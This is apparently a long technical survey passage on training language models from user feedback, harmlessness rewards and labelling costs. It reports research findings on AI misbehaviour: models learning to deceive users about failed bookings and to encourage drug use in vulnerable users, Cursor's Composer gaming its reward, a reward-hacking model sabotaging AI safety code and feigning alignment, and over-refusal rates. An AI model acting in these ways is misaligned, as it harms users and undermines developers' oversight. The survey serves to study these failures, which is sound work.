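Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on user feedback can teach a model worse behavior than saying goodbye too often, which is harmless. They trained safety-tuned models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds, using language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to simulate both the users and their ratings. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage drug use when the user wanted encouragement. In another, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

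The researchers then changed the simulated users in the therapy setting so that most were sensible and as few as 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The background text described this minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the text didn't explicitly describe the user as gullible.

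Two attempts to reduce the harmful behaviour had limited success. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced it in the therapy setting, though the model's benchmark scores improved. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little change after training on ratings, and no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

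Williams and colleagues point out that annotators are harder to target in this way. A user's messages reveal a lot about the user, but the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general.

The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often it happens. Five months later, the GPT-4o update showed that a similar but cruder failure could reach the public. Neither OpenAI's account nor Meta's describes a test of whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, and an average over a million prompts would not reveal such a difference.

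### Learning from what users say next

Users who complain usually say what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used users' messages in two ways. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote an answer in light of the user's next message, and the researchers trained the policy with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, the policy wrote 64 answers to a prompt, and a reward model ranked them given a persona, which is a summary of that user's past conversations. In both cases the users' messages came from WildChat, but Llama regenerated the chatbot's replies.

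On held-out conversations, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones from the user's point of view. The starting model won 32.5% of the time, the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%, and the one trained on personas won 51.3%. Ten people each compared answers for 50 turns, and they preferred the trained models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

Most of that gain did not depend on the users' feedback. When Llama wrote new answers without seeing the original or the complaint, the trained model still reached 46.3%, achieving about 70% of the improvement. A reward model without personas reached 47.9%. Filtering mattered more, since the gain shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5 when the researchers kept every rewrite instead of discarding those that a reward model rated below the original. The choice of which users' feedback to train on therefore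 depended on a reward model trained on other people's judgements.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to WildChat prompts, either from scratch or after seeing the user's complaint, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, using complaints raised the score on MT-Bench's short questions from 5.77 to 6.32, but lowered it on WildBench's longer and more precise questions from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Their method also lacked filtering and a rejected answer to learn from, the two features that helped Jin and colleagues most.

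Users often object when a model rightly declines to help, and a reward model trained on those objections learns to score refusals low. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b review such complaints, and it corrected only 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. On pairs where refusing was right, their smaller reward model chose the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But the corrections also pushed it towards over-refusal. On safe requests, it chose the helpful answer 72.0% of the time with them and 97.0% without them.

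Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the reward model. They show the policy the user's next message and recompute the probability of each token in the answer it follows. If token $i$ had probability $a_i$ before the policy saw the message and has $b_i$ afterwards, its advantage is

$$A_i=\log\frac{b_i}{a_i}$$

Suppose a user asks for Australia's capital in one word, receives "Canberra, founded in 1913", and replies "One word, please". If the reply lowers the probability of "founded" from 0.5 to 0.05, that token's advantage is −2.3. If it raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.8 to 0.9, that token's advantage is +0.12. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage.

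Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9 and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9 to 46.1, although the smaller model got slightly worse on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. If the policy already tends to change its answer when users object, training on a conversation where a user wrongly rejects a correct answer will make that answer less likely.

### Accepted suggestions and edited code

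Programmers have to work with the code they accept, so their approval is harder to win with charm. The company Cursor trains on it directly. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jain (2025), *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

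$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The policy therefore earns more reward by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor collects new user reactions and releases a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours, because the update is only valid for suggestions from the current policy. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, and the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions.

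By March 2026, Cursor was applying the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that in an A/B test, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. In response, Cursor counted broken commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such exploits sooner than a simulation would,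 but Cursor noticed the second only because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits.

Tencent trained a code-completion model on what programmers finally wrote, instead of on whether they pressed Tab to accept a suggestion. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, recorded the code at the cursor's position once the programmer had moved on. One language model trimmed this code to a sensible length, and another filtered out errors and private data. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to produce the resulting code, without using a reward. Over five months of such updates, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent Cloud's programmers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users. The model's share of all the code written also grew, so the increase did not come from offering fewer suggestions. *Echo* does not describe either comparison as a randomized test,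 so other changes may have contributed. Dong and colleagues also warn that a programmer's final version may be a hasty workaround, which the model would then learn as the ideal answer.

### Who reacts, and who agreed to it

People who react are not a random sample of users. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who asks only about tax has almost no influence. Training on hearts made Meta's model more bubbly. Yet Jin and colleagues had a model summarize the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, and in those summaries 84.5% favoured a serious, professional tone and 4.9% a casual one. The two studies cover different products and different signals, and a reward learned from one product may work badly in the other.

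Some reactions come from people who want the model to misbehave. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. Having more users helps reduce the effect of such quirks. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from the same amount of data from ten, and Peng and colleagues found the same when they increased the number of users tenfold. But the data still leaves out users who never react.

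Users' consent is also weaker than that of annotators, who know they are producing training data. WildChat's users received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Meta analysed conversations without names under its terms of service, after an internal board had judged the risk minimal. Someone who taps a heart to end a pleasant chat probably does not expect it to affect how the chatbot speaks to everybody else. For code, the user's employer also has an interest, and Dong and colleagues say that developers must remove proprietary logic as well as personal details. Asking a random sample of users for a rating, and telling them what it is for, would address both problems but would interrupt people who came for something else.

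## Harmlessness as a score, a limit or a rule

Training on user approval can reward dangerous replies, and ordinary verifiers don't check for harm, so developers need a separate signal for harmlessness. That signal matters more if training for reasoning weakens the model's existing safety training.

### Does training on verifiable rewards weaken harmlessness?

The largest reported losses in harmlessness come from models that learned to reason by imitation. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails safety dataset to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and three reasoning models built on it. A moderation model judged 16.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4% for the reasoning models. The test counts mild offences as well as grave ones. For example, one question asked for a Spanish swear word. All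 three reasoning models learned from written-out solutions through supervised fine-tuning, so these results are weak evidence about RLVR.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested RLVR directly by comparing models before and after training. The table gives the percentage of answers to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that HarmBench, a trained classifier, classified as harmful.

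| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math, GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on math | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
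| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Across these prompts and four smaller sets, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points on average, while fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety. But the average depends heavily on the two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before training and so had little room to get worse. Without those runs, the rate on the BeaverTails prompts rose by 2.8 points on average. All three RLVR runs that started from an instruction-tuned model raised the rate on these prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is too large to be sampling noise, although its results on the four smaller sets hardly changed.

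Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let $g$ be the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $s$ the chance that it leads to a safe one. With a KL penalty, RLVR reweights lines of reasoning by $e^{g/\beta}$, so the average safety of the responses to a prompt changes by at most

$$\frac{|\text{Cov}(s,\, e^{g/\beta})|}{\mathbb{E}[e^{g/\beta}]}$$

where the covariance and the mean are those of the starting model. If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. No response to a harmful request earns a verifiable reward, so the formula predicts no change on such requests.

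The argument's weakness is that it describes an ideal policy that can treat every prompt separately. In a real network, an update for a math problem changes parameters that also produce refusals. Cho and colleagues derive a second bound for cases where correctness and safety are related, but it is too loose to help when the KL penalty is weak, and they trained with $\beta$ at 0.001 or less. If half the lines of reasoning reach the correct answer and $\beta$ is close to zero, the bound allows safety to fall from 100% to 0%.

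#### DeepSeek-R1's safety evaluation

DeepSeek tested a production model whose training combined verifiable rewards with a safety reward model. Its staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, and translated them into English. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test with wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives percentages of all replies.

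| | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, adversarial wording | Refused, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, mainly on crime and harmful behaviour, and the gap was far wider when prompts were worded adversarially. DeepSeek's own service uses a separate filter, which looks for keywords and sends the conversations it flags to DeepSeek-V3 for review. The filter makes the service much safer, but people who download the model have to build their own.

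*DeepSeek-R1* reports a smaller difference on other tests. Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9 on six public safety benchmarks and V3 averaged 91.5. Nearly all of that gap came from HarmBench's set of harmful requests, on which R1 scored 35.0 and V3 scored 67.0. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score largely to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. R1 scored 58.0 on this set when its reasoning was hidden, so the reasoning often contained material that the final answer left out. In a version of the in-house test covering 50 languages, the two models scored almost the same.

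R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in all their later training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. Reasoning also does not always make a model less safe. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, though they warn that post-training and distillation can erode safety. Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning appears to seriously damage its safety, while RLVR on a model with existing safety training seems to do much less damage.

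#### The price of repairing it

Developers can restore harmlessness after reasoning training, but this can make the model reason less well. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. In the experiment that gave the tax its name, Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1, the most harmful of their three models, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In one version of the data, every refusal came with the same short thought. In another, each refusal came with a long chain of reasoning.

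The short version cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks dropped from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% of the original model, before it was trained to reason. The long version preserved more accuracy (56.3%) but left harmful answers at 30.8%. For LIMO, another of the three models, the long version did not reduce harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by eight points.

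Fine-tuning on one fixed short thought may have taught s1.1 to stop thinking, but length is not the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance. The data also contained no reasoning problems and no harmless requests. Including both, as DeepSeek did in R1's last stage, would probably have reduced the safety tax. Other remedies include freezing the parameters most important for reasoning and training for safety with verifiable rewards. *SAVeR²* takes the second approach and selects prompts of moderate difficulty, which should leave fewer groups of rollouts with identical scores.

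### Harmlessness as a score

The simplest way to add harmlessness is to combine it with helpfulness in one number. Suppose a user asks how to secretly read their partner's private messages. In this invented example, one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. A positive harm score means the reply is harmful. The lower rows subtract the harm score from the helpfulness score, with different weights on harm.

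| | Full instructions | Warning and lawful alternatives | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Harm | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total, equal weights | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total, harm counts 3 times | −2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Total, harm counts 8 times | −12 | 8.5 | 10 |

With equal weights, the harmful reply scores higher because its 3.5-point lead in helpfulness outweighs its 3 extra points of harm. Averaging the two scores instead of adding them would give the same ranking. Clearer instructions in the harmful reply would raise its total further, even though they would make it more dangerous.

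A heavier weight on harm fixes this, but if the weight is too heavy, the bare refusal scores higher than the useful alternatives. In this example, the alternatives score highest with any weight between about 1.2 and 5. The right range differs from prompt to prompt, so a single weight will allow harm on some prompts and cause over-refusal on others. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used fixed weights of this kind.

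#### Two aims inside one reward model

A developer who trains a single reward model on both kinds of judgement also blends them, but without choosing a weight. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined what happens inside such a model. They trained 54 small reward models on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, some on only the helpfulness comparisons, some on only the harmlessness comparisons, and some on both. The table shows how often each type of model scored the right response above the wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

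| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests that sound dangerous | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Unsafe counterparts of those requests | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| Offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |

The models trained only on harmlessness scored refusals higher almost regardless of the request, so a policy trained on their scores would over-refuse from the start. The models trained on both aims handled offensive requests well, but on dangerous requests they scored the compliant answer above the refusal more often than not.

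Tanwar and Atanasova trace the conflict to neurons that serve both aims. About half of the neurons most active in the helpfulness models were also among the most active in the harmlessness models, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim changed accuracy by little more than a point. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness model or the harmlessness model into a mixed model, the two sources tended to move its harmlessness accuracy in opposite directions.

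They also calculate that the mixed models retained only 57% to 62% of the correct choices made by at least one specialized model. This figure exaggerates the loss because the specialized models make nearly opposite choices on many safety tests, so one of them is often right only because it always picks the refusal or always picks the compliant answer. The models' small size may also contribute to the loss. They came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with mixed reward models. Separate reward models avoid the conflict during reward modeling, but the policy still has to learn both aims.

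### Harmlessness as a limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023) replaces the fixed weight with a limit on average harm. People compare responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $r$, and the harm comparisons train a cost model $c$. The policy then maximizes helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while the average cost stays at or below a threshold $\tau$:

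$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The original method sets $\tau$ to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix the zero point, so Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's loss that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, not a constraint. The training program therefore maximizes $r - \lambda(c-\tau)$, a form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also sets out, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a similar method for models that process images, gives the update for a threshold of zero:

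$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

Here $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, an average cost of 2 raises $\lambda$ to 1.22, so harm counts for more in the next update. If the average cost then drops to −1, $\lambda$ falls to 1.08. At each step the policy trains on a weighted score, as in the private messages example, but the weight is adjusted during training instead of being guessed in advance.

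The limit applies only to average harm, so a policy can meet it and still give some very harmful replies. If every prompt were the one about private messages, and the KL penalty were negligible, the most helpful policy within a limit of zero would give full instructions a third of the time. Its average harm would be $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1) = 0$. Harmless replies to ordinary questions can offset dangerous replies in the same way. A later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of only the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

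#### What a probabilistic guarantee covers

A policy can also meet the limit on the training sample by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, they add a safety margin to the measured average cost, so the policy has to stay further below the threshold. They then test the finished policy on prompts held back from training and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If $\bar c$ is the average cost on $m$ test prompts and $s_c$ is its standard deviation, the bound is

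$$\bar c + t\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's $t$ distribution and depends on the confidence required. The method returns the policy only if the bound is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

Suppose the threshold is zero, the required confidence is 90%, the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.04, so the policy passes. The same policy fails with 1,000 prompts because the bound rises to +0.02, which means there is too little evidence that the policy is safe.

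The method is guaranteed to return a policy above the threshold at most 10% of the time. This guarantee covers the average reply, as scored by the cost model, to prompts like those in the test, but not individual replies, mistakes in the cost model, or changes in what users ask. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reword harmful requests after release, and R1's results under adversarial wording show how much that can matter. Their cost model also leaves out the terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point, so a threshold of zero has no clear meaning until somebody checks which replies score above and below it.

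In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to support that rate. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12, in a single trial of each. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. By GPT-4's judgment, then, safety margins do not necessarily reduce helpfulness.

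### Harmlessness as a rule

Scores and limits both rely on a model's overall rating of harm. A developer can instead write down how the policy should respond to each kind of request and check whether it did. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Under their rules, the policy should refuse requests for criminal advice with a short apology and without judging the user. It should refuse requests about methods of self-harm while acknowledging the user's distress, and it should answer questions that merely sound dangerous.

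The rules consist of simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a response, and the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone. To set the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of different quality to each of 6,700 prompts. They fitted the weights so that a better response would score at least one point higher than a worse one. If the reward model scores a forbidden answer at 2 and a good refusal at 0.5, the rules must add at least 2.5 more to the refusal's score than to the answer's. The total reward is still a sum, so the rules act as a score whose weights come from explicit rankings.

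People labelled only 518 responses for this method, and OpenAI used the labels to refine the grader's instructions. The comparison model learned from annotators who knew the safety policy well and rated four responses to each of the same prompts from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then judged replies from each model without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered |
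|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rules cut over-refusal from 15.3% to 3.0%, but the model gave some unsafe replies that training on human ratings had prevented. Mu and colleagues summarize the balance with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two columns, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human ratings. This score treats a needless refusal as equally bad as a harmful answer. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, an automated grader found forbidden content in 4.0% of replies from the rule-trained model and 0.2% from the model trained on human ratings. A developer more worried about harm than inconvenience could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings.

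Human judgement does not have to produce over-refusal. Mu and colleagues blame it on vague instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own habits. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human ratings reduced over-refusal by 16%, so rules and human ratings can be used together.

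How well the rules work depends on how accurately a model applies them. OpenAI's largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and its smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests. A higher share of prompts that call for refusal made the policy safer but more likely to over-refuse.

#### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI later moved away from training models to either answer or refuse. For its reasoning models o1 and o3, it used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the behaviour of models trained this way still depended too much on how a request was phrased. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused to give the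 same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore rewarded the safety of the reply instead of the decision to refuse. One reward model gives a response a safety score $s$ from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation. In the example of the private messages, suppose the full instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the lawful alternatives 0.6 and 1, and the bare refusal 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.1. Helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal earns little. A reply with a minor violation can still win if it is helpful enough. For example, a borderline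 reply with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ would earn 0.63, more than the lawful alternatives.

OpenAI compared the two approaches using two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. A reasoning model graded replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and human reviewers judged some replies. In the first comparison, training on safe completions made replies safer when a request could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and left safety about the same on openly malicious requests. Across the tests, the remaining violations were less severe and the replies more helpful. OpenAI measured helpfulness only among replies graded safe, so the two models' averages cover different sets of replies.

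The company had also relaxed its rules on wrongdoing. It used to judge replies by whether the user was seeking advice, and now judges them by whether they would make harm materially easier. Some replies that once counted as violations are now acceptable. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes other developers moving in the same direction, though its own method leaves the boundary between answering and refusing in place and changes only what a refusal contains.

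### Does safety training on chat prompts protect a model elsewhere?

All these methods reward replies to a user's message. Models now also work as agents that edit files and run commands, often on tasks with a verifiable reward. Safety training in chat would make these agents safer only if the policy applied what it learned to these very different tasks.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked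 to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those prompts, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. This is more serious than being equally unsafe everywhere, because a developer who ran only the usual conversational tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

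Three remedies reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed from cheating. The first was to prevent the cheating itself, so a sound verifier protects harmlessness as well as accuracy. The second was safety training on a wider variety of prompts, including agent tasks. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model to act against its developers' wishes in general.

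Anthropic chose environments it knew to be vulnerable and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training. It still gives developers a reason to include agent tasks in both safety training prompts and later tests, however they add harmlessness to the reward.

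## What labels cost and how much they improve a model

Safety training that covers agent tasks as well as chat needs judgements about both, and someone has to supply them. When people do, the labels cost

$$c \times k \times M \times R$$

where $c$ is the price of one judgement, $k$ is the number of people who judge each pair, $M$ is the number of pairs, and $R$ is the number of times the developer collects a new set because the policy has changed. At \$1 per judgement, one person's verdict on each of 50,000 pairs costs \$50,000. With three people per pair and a second round of collection, the cost rises to \$300,000. In return the developer gets some improvement per added label, which is the rise in a measure of quality divided by the number of labels that produced it.

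The number of preference pairs used to train a reward model varies widely. DeepSeek used 66,000 for R1's helpfulness reward model, NVIDIA used 82,000 for Nemotron-Cascade, and Yin and colleagues used a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million. New rounds of labeling are necessary because a reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy's responses away from those the reward model was trained on.

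Adding prompts costs much less than adding labels. Once the labels have trained a reward model, it can score responses to any number of new prompts for the price of the computing. Yin and colleagues generated about 61,000 responses in their main chat run without needing any new human judgements. The run took at most 27 GPU-hours, or about \$50 at \$2 an hour. Human scores for the same responses would have cost \$61,000 at \$1 each. Their finding that conversation improved with more chat prompts therefore doesn't measure the value of more labels.

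### The price of one judgement

Published prices are scarce, and they depend on how much the judge has to read. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. Google Cloud's labelling service charged about \$0.11 per 50 words, and a typical item had 304 words, so a human judgement cost \$0.67. A GPT-4 judgement cost \$0.06, including a second reading with the summaries in reverse order.

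*HRLAIF* (2024) gives prices in yuan. Three annotators judged each pair for ¥6.3, or roughly \$0.90. Ranking nine responses to one prompt involves 36 pairs, which cost about ¥150 with people and ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. (At ¥6.3 a pair, the human figure should be ¥227, so the estimate must assume some saving.)

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

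| Estimate | Human judgement | AI judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | \$0.67 | \$0.06 |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | ¥2.1 | ¥0.01 per pair |
| Lambert, 2026 | \$1 or more | Under \$0.01 |

Labels from people cost 11 times as much as labels from a model in the 2023 estimate and at least 100 times as much in the 2026 one. Lambert expects the gap to keep growing, because human labour costs about the same from year to year while models get better and cheaper.

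These are mostly prices for general annotators. Specialists cost more, and difficult material takes longer to judge. A doctor who charges \$120 an hour and spends ten minutes checking two answers about drug interactions would cost \$20 per label. Ratings from users, by contrast, cost a developer almost nothing.

### DeepSeek-R1's labels at human prices

DeepSeek-R1 gives an example of how much labels could cost for a real system. Its two reward models learned from 172,000 labels. DeepSeek-V3 judged 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, and another 106,000 responses were marked safe or unsafe. The table shows what the labels would have cost if people had made one judgement for each. The \$5 price is an illustrative figure for more careful work.

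| Price per judgement | Helpfulness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.67 | \$44,000 | \$71,000 | \$115,000 |
| \$1 | \$66,000 | \$106,000 | \$172,000 |
| \$5 | \$330,000 | \$530,000 | \$860,000 |

DeepSeek did not pay these amounts. DeepSeek-V3 judged each of the 66,000 pairs four times, and at a cent each those 264,000 judgements would have cost \$2,640. The company has not disclosed who made the safety labels or what they cost.

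*DeepSeek-R1* reports a compute bill of \$294,000, assuming a rental price of \$2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero cost \$202,000, creating the fine-tuning data cost \$10,000, and training R1 itself cost \$82,000. Human labels would have cost more than training R1 even at \$0.67 each, and almost three times the whole compute bill at \$5 each.

The comparison overstates how expensive labels are because the \$294,000 excludes the cost of the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that cost as about \$6 million, so human labels at \$5 each would have added about 14% to the combined compute cost. Developers can also reuse labels. Researchers were still training reward models in 2026 on the comparisons in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022.

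On the other hand, the table includes no cost for wasted labels. DeepSeek discarded pairs whose responses scored about the same, so people would have had to judge more than 66,000 pairs. If three people labeled each item, the cheapest total would rise from \$115,000 to \$346,000.

### Why annotators' disagreement makes labels dearer

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs when they labelled data for InstructGPT. Lee and colleagues cite agreement of 73% to 77% for OpenAI's earlier dataset of summary comparisons.

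A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator picks the wrong one at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator is wrong 16% of the time. Errors pull the average label towards a tie and shrink the signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. To make up for this, a developer needs more labels by a factor of about

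$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{2a-1}$$

This is 2.2 at 73% agreement and 5 at 60%. Taking the majority vote of three people raises label accuracy from 84% to 93% but triples the price of each label.

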